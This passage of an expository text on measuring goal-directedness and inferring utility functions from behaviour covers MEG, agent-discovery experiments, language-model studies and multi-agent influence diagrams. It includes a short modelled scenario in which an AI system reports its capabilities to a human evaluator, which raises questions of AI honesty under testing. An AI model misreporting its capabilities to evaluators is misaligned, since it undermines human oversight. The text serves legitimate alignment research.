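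The utility of a complete outcome is then a sum with one term for each variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct effects. This can shrink the set of candidates. For a chain of ten yes-or-no variables, an unrestricted utility function needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 numbers, but one that meets the condition needs at most 40.

In the mouse's graph of S, D and T, however, the condition excludes no candidates. An arrow connects every pair of variables, so the term for S can depend on all three. The condition therefore still allows the candidate that rewards whatever the mouse does and so fits any behaviour.

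The condition does exclude candidates if we add the bell that tells the mouse whether to fetch the cheese or avoid it. The bell directly affects only the move, so the condition requires that, once the move is fixed, the value the bell adds doesn't depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese. The utility function that perfectly predicts an obedient mouse gives +1 when the result matches the bell and −1 when it doesn't. The condition rules out this candidate because the value the bell adds depends entirely on the result.

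If a trainer praises the mouse for obeying, a modeller can fix this by adding praise as a variable, with arrows from the bell and the result. The mouse's utility can then depend on praise. Vassend already requires the graph to include such shared effects. If nobody praises the mouse and it simply likes to obey, the condition excludes its real goal. Vassend offers the condition as a standard for reasonable preferences, and an animal or a trained AI system may not meet it.

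### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such remedy can make goal-directedness an objective, measurable property. A goal can be described at any level of detail. The mouse may want cheese, this particular piece, only mozzarella, or cheese with olives but not cheese alone. It might even be satisfied by legal ownership of the cheese. Someone has to list the possible goals before a measure can compare them, and outside toy examples no such list is complete.

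They also argue from Dennett's view that attributing a goal is justified whenever it yields good predictions. Several different attributions may then be justified in different contexts, so a score describes how well a model fits a system, not something discovered inside it.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and a mouse may reliably find cheese while representing only something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals have no unique signature in the weights, although they allow that their classifiers may have been unsuited to the problem. The experiment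 is also only indirect evidence against Xu and Rivera, because Xu and Rivera trained their classifiers on activations (the values a network computes while it runs) to distinguish training with sparse rewards from training with dense ones.

One reply is that a measure relative to stated candidates makes the interpretation explicit. Two observers who use the same diagram, policy and candidates will compute the same MEG, so observers whose results differ can look for the assumption they disagree on. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as heuristics if researchers state the assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

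The observer's influence on the result is also limited. Once the diagram fixes the decisions and what the agent observes, no set of candidates can raise MEG above log n − H(π), so a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin scores 0 whatever goals the observer considers. The observer can also test whether a finer description improves the prediction, as in the four-dish example, so the level of detail need not be arbitrary.

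But stating the candidates doesn't help an evaluator who hasn't thought of the right one. For safety, Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents, and look for features such as persistence without naming a goal first. Whoever runs the simulation must still decide what to record and what counts as persistence. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that people's uses of language models keep changing, so a simulation that is realistic today may not remain realistic.

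### Supplying the goal to a language model

An evaluator can avoid the search for candidates by telling the system what to do. Everitt and colleagues did this in 2025 with eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using the measure described earlier that compares performance with what a model's abilities would allow. The models moved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement of a block had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of its height. There were four tasks:

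- Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- Plan two such towers and build them, while a fifth of the actions go wrong at random and a fifth of the replies include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Do all of this without being told the heights.

Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers measured its errors on the subtasks and combined them in 10,000 simulations per task and setting. For instance, they added a model's typical measuring errors to the true heights and worked out which tower it would have built.

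No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Long conversations don't explain most of the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same subtasks one by one in a single conversation.

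The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash at the top. Apart from the Gemini models, their order was also similar in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not close the gap.

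A model that scores low on this measure falls short of the goal in the prompt, but it may also be pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A candidate utility function that penalises each measurement might therefore predict the models' behaviour better than one that rewards only the tower. The score also depends on how the researchers divide a task. Several models made full use of their abilities when dividing blocks of known height, but not when they had to measure the blocks.

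### Adding beliefs to the candidates

An agent can also fall short of its goal because it is mistaken about the world. Arghal and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, on grids of five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. They used ten grids for each combination and ran the model ten times on each grid. The model's text input always showed the whole grid. The model made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference.

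The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The network was right for about 70% of squares, and its best predictions of the model's and the goal's positions were, on average, less than two squares off. The researchers used these predictions to build a map of the model's apparent beliefs, and checked whether the model's moves were optimal on that map.

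| Grid | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes on the true grid that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, the decoded maps accounted for 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grids. Arghal and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the model's failures to an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But with only four possible moves, even a very inaccurate map would make some mistakes look optimal by chance. The decoded maps also predicted the moves slightly worse overall than the true grids.

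Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because each map gives a single position for the model and for the goal, while the activations are vaguer. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the moves agreed with the decoded maps more often than with the true grids. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a move counts as optimal whenever it is optimal for at least one candidate position, adding positions can never lower the score, just as adding utility functions can never lower MEG. A fairer test would allow the same number of positions chosen at random near the true ones.

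*Math for AI safety* notes that behaviour cannot determine both an agent's goal and its model of the world without further assumptions. Beliefs decoded from activations provide additional evidence, but it is less clear whether GPT-OSS-20B uses the decoded map to choose its moves. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was elsewhere. This changed its choice of moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

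## How far can observation and experiment narrow down the candidates?

An observer with a prior over the candidate utility functions can update it by Bayes' rule each time the agent acts. Milch and Koller solve Iraq's influence diagram and turn its decisions into chance nodes, so that they can use the same rule to reason backwards from Iraq's actions. In their example, the United States starts with a probability of 0.8 that its vaccine works. If its satellites see a fire at the weapons plant, that probability falls below 0.8. If the network has a preference node, the same calculation updates the probability of each candidate utility function.

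### From one move to a preference

Suppose an onlooker can see both the mouse and the cheese. The onlooker's prior is 0.6 for a mouse that wants cheese (θ = +1), 0.2 for an indifferent one (θ = 0) and 0.2 for one that dislikes cheese (θ = −1). Milch and Koller assume a perfectly rational decision-maker, which they would like to relax. We can do so with the formula used to compute MEG, in which β sets how sharply the mouse favours the better move. If π_θ is the policy of candidate θ, then after seeing the mouse make move d in situation s, the onlooker's new probability for θ is

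P(θ | s, d) = P(θ) × π_θ(d | s) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) × π_θ′(d | s)

With β = log 2, one move towards the cheese gives the following result.

| θ | Prior | Probability of approaching | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Each further approach multiplies the odds of liking versus indifference by 1.6, and the odds of liking versus dislike by 4. If the mouse approaches in eight of ten runs, the probability that it likes cheese is 0.95, and the probability that it dislikes cheese is below 0.0001.

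An onlooker who sees the mouse go left but can't see the cheese learns nothing about θ, because all three kinds of mouse go left half the time. The move becomes informative if the onlooker later finds out where the cheese was. If the cheese was on the left, the probability that the mouse wants cheese rises to 0.77, as before.

### The assumed rationality

The same approach leads to different conclusions depending on how rational the onlooker takes the mouse to be.

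| Assumed β | Wants cheese | Indifferent | Dislikes cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| log 2 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| ∞ | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 |
| −log 2 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, so its behaviour gives no evidence about its preferences. At β = −log 2 it favours whatever it likes less, so an approach suggests dislike. The figure of 0.86 for a perfectly rational mouse depends on another assumption, that an indifferent mouse approaches with probability 1/2. If an indifferent mouse always approached, the figure would be 0.75.

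Assuming perfect rationality also makes the inference brittle. If the mouse approaches once and then flees once, the onlooker rules out that it wants or dislikes cheese and becomes certain that it is indifferent. With β = log 2, the onlooker assigns a probability of 0.54 to it wanting cheese after the same two moves.

The onlooker could also treat β as unknown and give it a prior. Suppose β is log 2 or −log 2 with equal probability, and in a long record the mouse approaches the cheese 80% of the time. The mouse may want cheese and usually choose well, or dislike cheese and usually choose badly. Both explanations predict the record equally well, so the odds between them stay at the prior's three to one however long the onlooker watches.

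### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Changing the environment doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because in any Markov decision process a soft-optimal policy depends only on the product of β and the utility function, as MacDermott and colleagues prove. The onlooker has to assume that β is positive to conclude that a mouse wants cheese.

Beliefs add a further unknown. Suppose the mouse can only smell the cheese and believes, with probability b, that the smell comes from the correct side. Going towards the smell then has an expected utility of bθ − (1 − b)θ = θ(2b − 1), and going the other way has minus that. The mouse goes towards the smell with probability

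1 / (1 + exp(−2 × β × θ × (2b − 1)))

All three of these mice do so 80% of the time:

- a mouse that wants cheese, trusts its nose completely and has β = log 2;
- a mouse that wants cheese, trusts its nose with probability 0.75 and has β = log 4;
- a mouse that dislikes cheese, is certain that the smell comes from the wrong side and has β = log 2.

The onlooker can remove b from the problem by letting the mouse see the cheese. A mouse that wants cheese will then approach it, and one that dislikes cheese will flee.

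Even if the agent is perfectly rational and has true beliefs, its policy may be optimal for many utility functions. In the maze with a burrow and two rooms, suppose the mouse always goes to the first room. Its reward there must be at least as high as in the burrow or the second room, but we can't tell which of those two it prefers or how much better the first room is. An indifferent mouse could also behave this way, since indifference is consistent with any behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inferring reward functions from behaviour in 2000, and any such method needs a rule for choosing among the functions that fit. In 2023 Joar Skalse and colleagues studied this problem as partial identifiability, meaning that the data narrow the reward function down to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

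Different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a mouse gets +1 for entering the hall of the maze and −1 for leaving it, and every run starts and ends outside the hall. The two rewards always cancel, so this mouse ranks all routes the same way as a mouse that doesn't care about the hall. No experiment using only such runs can distinguish the two mice, but they could behave differently in a new maze where a run may end inside the hall.

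### Choosing environments as experiments

An experimenter can learn more by choosing which decisions the agent faces. Suppose a mouse assigns utility 1 to a whole block of cheese, 0 to nothing, and c, between 0 and 1, to a crumb. It can take the crumb for certain or gamble, getting the block with probability p and nothing otherwise. A perfectly rational mouse gambles if p is greater than c.

If p is always 0.5, the experimenter can only learn whether c is above or below 0.5. If the experimenter instead sets p to the middle of the range still possible for c before each choice, every choice halves that range, and after ten choices it is 1/1,024 wide.

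A less rational mouse gambles with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(p − c))). Knowing this probability at two different values of p is enough to determine both c and β, but knowing it at only one is not.

| | Gambles when p = 0.5 | Gambles when p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.25, β = 5.5 | 80% | 94% |
| c = 0, β = 2.8 | 80% | 89% |

This assumes that the mouse knows p and that its β doesn't change with the offer. If larger stakes or unfamiliar offers made the mouse more careful, we could mistake a change in β for a difference in how much it values crumbs.

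Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this kind of experiment in 2016. As Arghal and colleagues summarise the result, behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under four strong assumptions:

- The environment is fully observable.
- The agent is goal-directed in the sense that it maximises utility perfectly.
- It generalises perfectly to new environments.
- The observer can design environments and evaluate the agent in them.

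Arghal and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold for agents built from language models. In the crumb experiment, the third assumption would require the mouse to respond correctly to each new value of p without practice.

A well-chosen environment can still reveal a preference that a stronger goal would otherwise hide. Arghal and colleagues built grids with two equally good routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. If a model's utility depended only on reaching the goal, it would have no reason to prefer either route, but GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The model may value the key in itself, or it may have wrongly expected to need it, although its input showed the whole grid. Placing the key on a slightly longer route would measure how much farther the model will travel to get it, but would not show which explanation is right.

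### Testing whether a policy adapts

So far the observer has known which variable is the agent's decision and which variables it might care about. Kenton and colleagues use experiments to identify both. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

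Kenton and colleagues argue that their approach improves on that of Orseau and colleagues, who classify a system by how well a goal compresses the description of its behaviour. The description of a single choice between left and right is too short to compress further. An observer who looks only at a system's behaviour may also mistake a rock for an agent.

The definition also means that a thermostat on its own is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

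Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a three-step algorithm for an experimenter who can intervene on mechanism variables as well as ordinary ones.

1. Take each pair of variables in turn, including the mechanism variables. Hold everything else fixed, vary one of the pair, and draw an arrow to the other if its distribution changes.
2. Look at each arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V. Mark it as *terminal* if V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when V no longer affects anything.
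3. Wherever a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's, label V a decision and W a utility.

In the icy-floor example, a mouse ends up on the side it chooses with probability p = 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left 30%. If the experimenter changes p to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, these figures swap and the mouse learns to choose left. Changing only q, to 0.1, has the same effect. The mouse's decision rule therefore responds to both p and q.

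The second step shows which of these matters to the mouse for its own sake. If the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it stands, the mouse has no reason to respond to p. The arrow from p therefore isn't terminal, and the mouse cares about its position only as a means to cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to cut, so the mouse still responds to q unless its choice has no effect on its position. The algorithm thus labels the choice as the decision and getting the cheese as the utility.

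A mouse that dislikes cheese would also respond to p and q, so it would produce the same arrows, whereas an indifferent mouse would respond to neither. The arrows therefore rule out θ = 0 but not θ = −1. The observer can rule out θ = −1 from the direction in which the policy changes, again assuming that the mouse doesn't systematically choose what it likes less.

### When the algorithm recovers the right diagram

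Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns the correct graph under five assumptions.

- Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, its own decisions and utilities are linked by causal paths, and no such paths link them to another agent's.
- Each agent behaves optimally after every intervention on the mechanisms, which requires it to know about the intervention.
- If several decision rules are equally good, the agent always picks the same one.
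- Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows leading into them.
- The experimenter can make any variable any deterministic function of its parents.

To measure a decision rule exactly, the experimenter would need to watch infinitely many runs after the mouse had finished learning, and repeat this for each intervention. The algorithm can find a decision under weaker conditions, as long as some available intervention changes the agent's best policy and the agent can respond to it. But it may then also mislabel some other variables as decisions.

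The first assumption excludes some important cases. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human and the robot share a utility, and the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter records the mouse's choice and position but not the cheese, the algorithm labels the position as the utility, because the mouse responds to p and the model contains no variable further along the path. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the choice of variables, which they call a frame.

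Within a frame, the tests can show that a diagram is wrong. The section on incentives described a learning system that one can draw either as a single agent or as a component that only estimates values. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose. Both adapt, so the algorithm finds two agents. A diagram with the critic as the only agent is therefore incorrect, and would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent is accurate.

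### The objection about mechanism variables

MacDermott and colleagues object that this method's result depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. In their mouse example, the position of the cheese, S, determines which move leads to cheese, just as q does in Kenton and colleagues' example. If the modeller labels S as a mechanism, the mouse's response to it is a change of decision rule, and the algorithm finds an agent. If S is an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, the algorithm finds no agent, even though the mouse behaves the same way. MEG avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels, and it also gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no.

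Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of variable by asking whether an intervention applies to every run or only to one. By this standard, S is an ordinary variable if the cheese moves between runs and part of a mechanism if it stays in place for a month. This makes the labels less arbitrary, but the modeller still has to decide what counts as one run. If a month of feeding is a single run, the cheese's position is an ordinary variable again.

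### Goals that fit only one environment

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, MEG, doesn't necessarily generalise beyond the distribution of situations in which the observer computed it, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores. Suppose a mouse can turn right into a maze with ten junctions and cheese at the end of only one route, or left into ten junctions with no cheese anywhere. Two mice would both solve the maze perfectly if they entered it, but one always turns right and the other always turns left. There are 2,048 routes in all, so the first mouse has a MEG of log 2,048, or 7.6. The second always takes one of the 2,047 routes without cheese, so its MEG is only log(2,048/2,047), or 0.0005. Its skill in the maze doesn't affect its score because it never goes there.

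A spurious goal may also fit an agent's behaviour in only one environment. For example, if a mouse collects straw that always lies beside cheese, it has a MEG of 0.69 for both straw and cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions could distinguish true goals from spurious ones, as Kenton and colleagues do with their own criterion, but leave this for future work.

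Suppose an experimenter now puts the straw on the side away from the cheese in every run. The mouse always goes to the straw, so it always avoids the cheese. Its MEG for cheese in this new environment is still 0.69, because the measure allows β to be negative. An observer who scored each environment separately would therefore not discover that cheese is a spurious goal. The observer has to fit a single β to both environments. If each supplies half the runs, the mouse gets the cheese half the time, and its MEG is 0 for cheese and 0.69 for straw.

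### Bounds on predicting behaviour in a new environment

An observer who knows the utility function may still be unable to predict what an agent will do somewhere new, because the agent's choice also depends on what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive how much an observer can conclude. They make three main assumptions:

- The AI chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model of the world.
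- It is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match what really happens in the training environment.
- The observer has data on the results of every decision in that environment, including the utility.

Bellot and colleagues call the AI *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

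In one example, an AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 to give patients the best chance of recovery. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. The AI then treats patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will it choose?

The drug changes nothing for the 40% who would have been at level 1 anyway, and they give treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The training data never show how the other 60% would respond at level 1, so the AI may believe anything about their response. They contribute −0.6 if it believes that only treatment 0 would work for them, and +0.6 if it believes that only treatment 1 would. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1 has an advantage of anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't rule out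 either choice. Bellot and colleagues confirm this by constructing two models that agree with all the training data. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

For a case like this, with two treatments and no other information about the patient, their theorem gives the lowest possible advantage as

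P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P₀(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1

where Z is the blood pressure, Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and the subscript is the treatment. The AI is predictable if this is above 0 for one of the treatments. The more common the new situation was in training, the more likely that is. If 80% of patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, the lowest advantage of treatment 1 would be 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose it.

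The result is exact, because when the inequality fails, each treatment is one that some grounded AI would choose. Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range, as long as the AI is grounded in those too. If one of those environments already fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1, the observer can read off the AI's preference directly.

Bellot and colleagues also work out what happens under other assumptions. The table gives the lowest possible advantage of each treatment over the other.

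| Case | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A drug fixes blood pressure at level 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's beliefs about training are slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same, but the AI pursues a related goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of the new patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that no record of behaviour, however long, could rule out any decision in that case. In the second row, up to a tenth of the probability in the AI's beliefs may be misplaced. They estimated the two figures in that row by random sampling, which tends to miss the extremes. Moving a tenth of the probability in the least favourable direction gives −0.6 and −0.9.

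An AI that isn't perfectly rational is harder to predict. Bellot and colleagues model such an AI as reliably rejecting a decision only if another is better by more than a margin λ. In the case where 80% of patients had been at level 1, the observer could still predict the choice if λ were 0.1 but not if it were 0.3.

Behaviour reveals even less about whether an AI intends to be fair. Bellot and colleagues count an AI as intending to be fair if, by its own model, a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. They prove that any behaviour of a grounded AI is compatible with this intention. The same behaviour is also compatible with the AI believing that group membership makes a large difference, so an observer can never tell from behaviour alone whether the AI is fair in this sense.

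The case of a related goal is closest to an unknown utility function. The observer measures recovery, Y, but the AI has learned to pursue its own notion of health, Y*. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are connected, the lowest possible advantage of either treatment is −1, and the observer can't predict anything. If the AI counts a patient who recovers as healthy with probability at least α, the lowest advantage of a treatment is α times the probability, in training, that a patient is at level 1 and recovers with that treatment, minus 1. With α = 0.9, the lowest advantage of treatment 1 is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. Even with α = 1 it is −0.6, compared with −0.4 for a known utility function, because the AI may also count some patients who haven't recovered as healthy.

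## What if several agents are uncertain about one another's utility functions?

So far, the observer has only watched the agent or arranged its surroundings. An observer with its own utility function is another agent, and each may have to guess what the other wants. Milch and Koller's method can represent the beliefs of any number of agents, but it computes decisions for only one. They note that maximising expected utility is not enough when several agents decide, because no agent starts with probabilities for what the others will do.

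### Several agents in one diagram

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which assign each decision and utility node to a particular agent. Each agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its own utilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent could increase its expected utility by changing only its own policy.

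Suppose a person now decides whether the position of the cheese, S, is left or right. She wants to watch the mouse, and the only window is on the left, so her utility is 1 if the mouse goes left and 0 if it goes right. The mouse sees S and then moves. Its utility parameter θ is +1, 0 or −1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and arrows run from θ to the mouse's decision and its utility. No arrow runs from θ to S, because the person doesn't know whether the mouse wants cheese.

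| θ | Prior | Chance of going left if the cheese is on the left | Chance of going left if the cheese is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The person should put the cheese on the left, which gives her an expected utility of 0.7. If she knew θ, she could put the cheese on the right for a mouse that dislikes it, and her expected utility would be 0.9. Learning the mouse's taste would therefore raise her expected utility by 0.2.

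John Harsanyi proposed this way of handling unknown preferences in 1967. It turns uncertainty about which game the agents are playing into uncertainty about a chance event in a single game they all know. *Bayesian Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, calls each agent's private value its type. It defines a Bayesian game by the agents, their actions, their possible types, a shared prior over those types, and utility functions that depend on both actions and types. In a diagram, each type is a chance node that only its owner observes. This node works like the preference node of a single decision-maker. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, only the human has a type node.

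The person can have a type too. Suppose the window is on the left or the right with equal probability, and only she knows which. She will put the cheese on the same side as the window, so the mouse can infer the window's location from the cheese's location. To do so, the mouse has to know what she believes about its taste for cheese. If she thought it probably disliked cheese, she would put the cheese on the opposite side.

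Even a small game can have several equilibria. With the window on the left again, suppose every type of mouse plans to go right if it sees cheese on the left. The person then does better by putting the cheese on the right, where she still expects 0.3. The mouse never sees cheese on the left, so its plan does not lower its expected utility, and this is also a Nash equilibrium. But a mouse that wanted cheese would not carry out the plan if it did see cheese on the left. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such plans by requiring best responses in every self-contained part of the game, including parts that the agents never reach. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) notes that this concept extends to *causal games*, which are MAIDs with causal arrows. In its example, one agent tries to deter another from an aggressive operation, and the game has eight Nash equilibria. In one of them,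 the deterring agent sends an explicit warning if its capabilities are strong and a vague one otherwise.

### What a common prior rules out

Suppose the person assigns probability 0.6 to the mouse disliking cheese and 0.2 to it wanting cheese. The window is on the left, so she puts the cheese on the right. If the mouse assumes that she expects it to want cheese, it will conclude that the window is on the right. The mouse knows its own taste and is wrong only about what she believes that taste to be.

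Under a common prior, such a disagreement must come from different observations. The modeller could add a node for such an observation, such as the person having seen other mice run from cheese, and the mouse would then have to consider that the person might have seen this. But Milch and Koller point out that it may be impractical to include everything that made the agents' beliefs differ.

One can also remove the disagreement by changing the utilities. Gal and Pfeffer (2014), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, cite a proof by Myerson that any finite game with inconsistent beliefs can be converted into one with a common prior and the same expected utilities. In the example, the person can use the mouse's prior of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 if we multiply her utility by 1/3 when θ is +1 and by 3 when it is −1. Cheese on the right is then worth

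0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.7

which is what she expects with her own beliefs and her original utility. Her choices stay the same, but the new model describes a person who cares nine times as much about watching a mouse that dislikes cheese as one that wants it. Gal and Pfeffer object that the beliefs and utilities in the converted game are fundamentally different from the original ones. For an observer who wants to find out what she values, this is a serious distortion.

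The standard model also fixes everything except the payoffs. Jackson and colleagues assume that all the possible games have the same agents and strategies. The model therefore doesn't cover a person who thinks the mouse can only smell the cheese, when the mouse can in fact see it, because that person's graph is different.

### A diagram for each point of view

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) lets agents disagree about the game and about one another's beliefs. Its incomplete-information MAID (II-MAID) contains a set of models, one of which is true. Each model consists of an ordinary MAID and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the whole set of models. A coherence condition ensures that agents know their own beliefs by requiring each agent to give probability 1 to the models in which it has the beliefs it actually has.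 An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of the true model.

In one example, an AI system tells a human whether its capabilities are high or low, and the human then decides whether to deploy it. The human can see the true capabilities and is testing whether the AI is honest. The AI wrongly believes that the human can see only the report and is testing for dangerous capabilities. It also believes that this is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Two models are enough to represent this example.

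| Model | What it describes | The human is certain of | The AI is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (true) | A test of honesty | H | A |
| A | A test of capabilities | A | A |

To find what the human thinks the AI believes, we start in row H and look up the human's belief, which is H. We then look up the AI's belief in row H, which is A. To find what the AI thinks the human believes, we start in row H again and look up the AI's belief, which is A. We then look up the human's belief in row A, which is also A. We can repeat these lookups any number of times, so two rows describe an infinite hierarchy of beliefs.

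A common prior p would have to satisfy

p(M′) = Σ_M p(M) × P_i^M(M′)

for every agent i and model M′, where P_i^M(M′) is the probability that agent i gives to M′ in model M. The AI gives H a probability of 0 in both rows, so p(H) must be 0. Foxabbott and colleagues conclude that the example has no common prior. Strictly, the equation does have a solution, with p(A) = 1, but this prior gives probability zero to the true situation. The human's certainty about H could not come from updating such a prior. In general, agents with a common prior can be certain of something false only in situations to which the prior gives probability zero. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir for the point that consistent beliefs are a set of measure zero among all the beliefs agents could have, so beliefs picked at random would almost never fit a common prior.

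People and AI systems may think only a few steps ahead, so there is also a finite version. A depth-0 model for an agent fixes the policies of all the other agents, which leaves an ordinary single-agent decision problem. In a model of depth k, the agents have beliefs about models of depth k − 1 or less, at least one of which has depth exactly k − 1.

### Equivalence to game trees

Game theorists usually represent a game with several moves as an extensive form game, a tree that branches at every decision and chance event and marks the points that an agent cannot tell apart when it decides. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) gives procedures for converting ordinary MAIDs into such trees and back. Foxabbott and colleagues apply these procedures to every model in a set and copy the beliefs across. They prove that the resulting trees with incomplete information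 are equivalent to the II-MAID, in the sense that each agent's policies in one correspond to policies in the other with the same expected utility by that agent's own beliefs.

The equivalence holds only for the *interim* stage, when each agent already knows its own beliefs. Harsanyi's games also have an earlier stage, in which chance draws the types from the common prior. An II-MAID has no such stage because it has no common prior to specify how the true model came about.

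The equivalence implies that an II-MAID has a Nash equilibrium if the set of models and the range of every variable are finite and no agent forgets what it has observed or done. But Foxabbott and colleagues argue that these equilibria are often unrealistic, because they don't require an agent to expect the others to behave rationally.

The mouse example shows the problem. Suppose the person is certain that θ is +1 and that this is common knowledge. In fact θ is −1, meaning that the mouse dislikes cheese, and the mouse knows both this and what she believes. The mouse's policy must specify what it would do for either value of θ, because she uses the part for θ = +1 to predict its behaviour. Since the mouse is certain that θ is −1, it expects to lose nothing whatever it plans for +1. Suppose it plans to avoid the cheese in that case too. The person's best response is then to put the cheese on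 the right, and the mouse goes left, which is where she wants it. Each agent's policy is a best response given that agent's beliefs, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the person believes that the mouse likes cheese, so she has no reason to expect it to avoid the cheese.

A Bayesian equilibrium would exclude this case because it requires a best response in every state that appears in anyone's beliefs. In the state she imagines, the mouse would do better by approaching. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that Bayesian equilibria exist for finite game trees of this kind. They don't extend the concept to II-MAIDs because, they argue, it belongs to the earlier stage, which these diagrams don't represent.

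### Recursive best response

Their alternative works up from the bottom of a finite hierarchy. At depth 0, the other agents' policies are fixed, so one can find the agent's best policy by ordinary expected-utility maximisation, starting with its last decisions. That policy then replaces the agent's beliefs in the model above, which reduces the hierarchy's depth by one. After k rounds, every agent in the true model has a policy.

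In the mouse example, suppose the person thinks that the mouse expects her to toss a coin.

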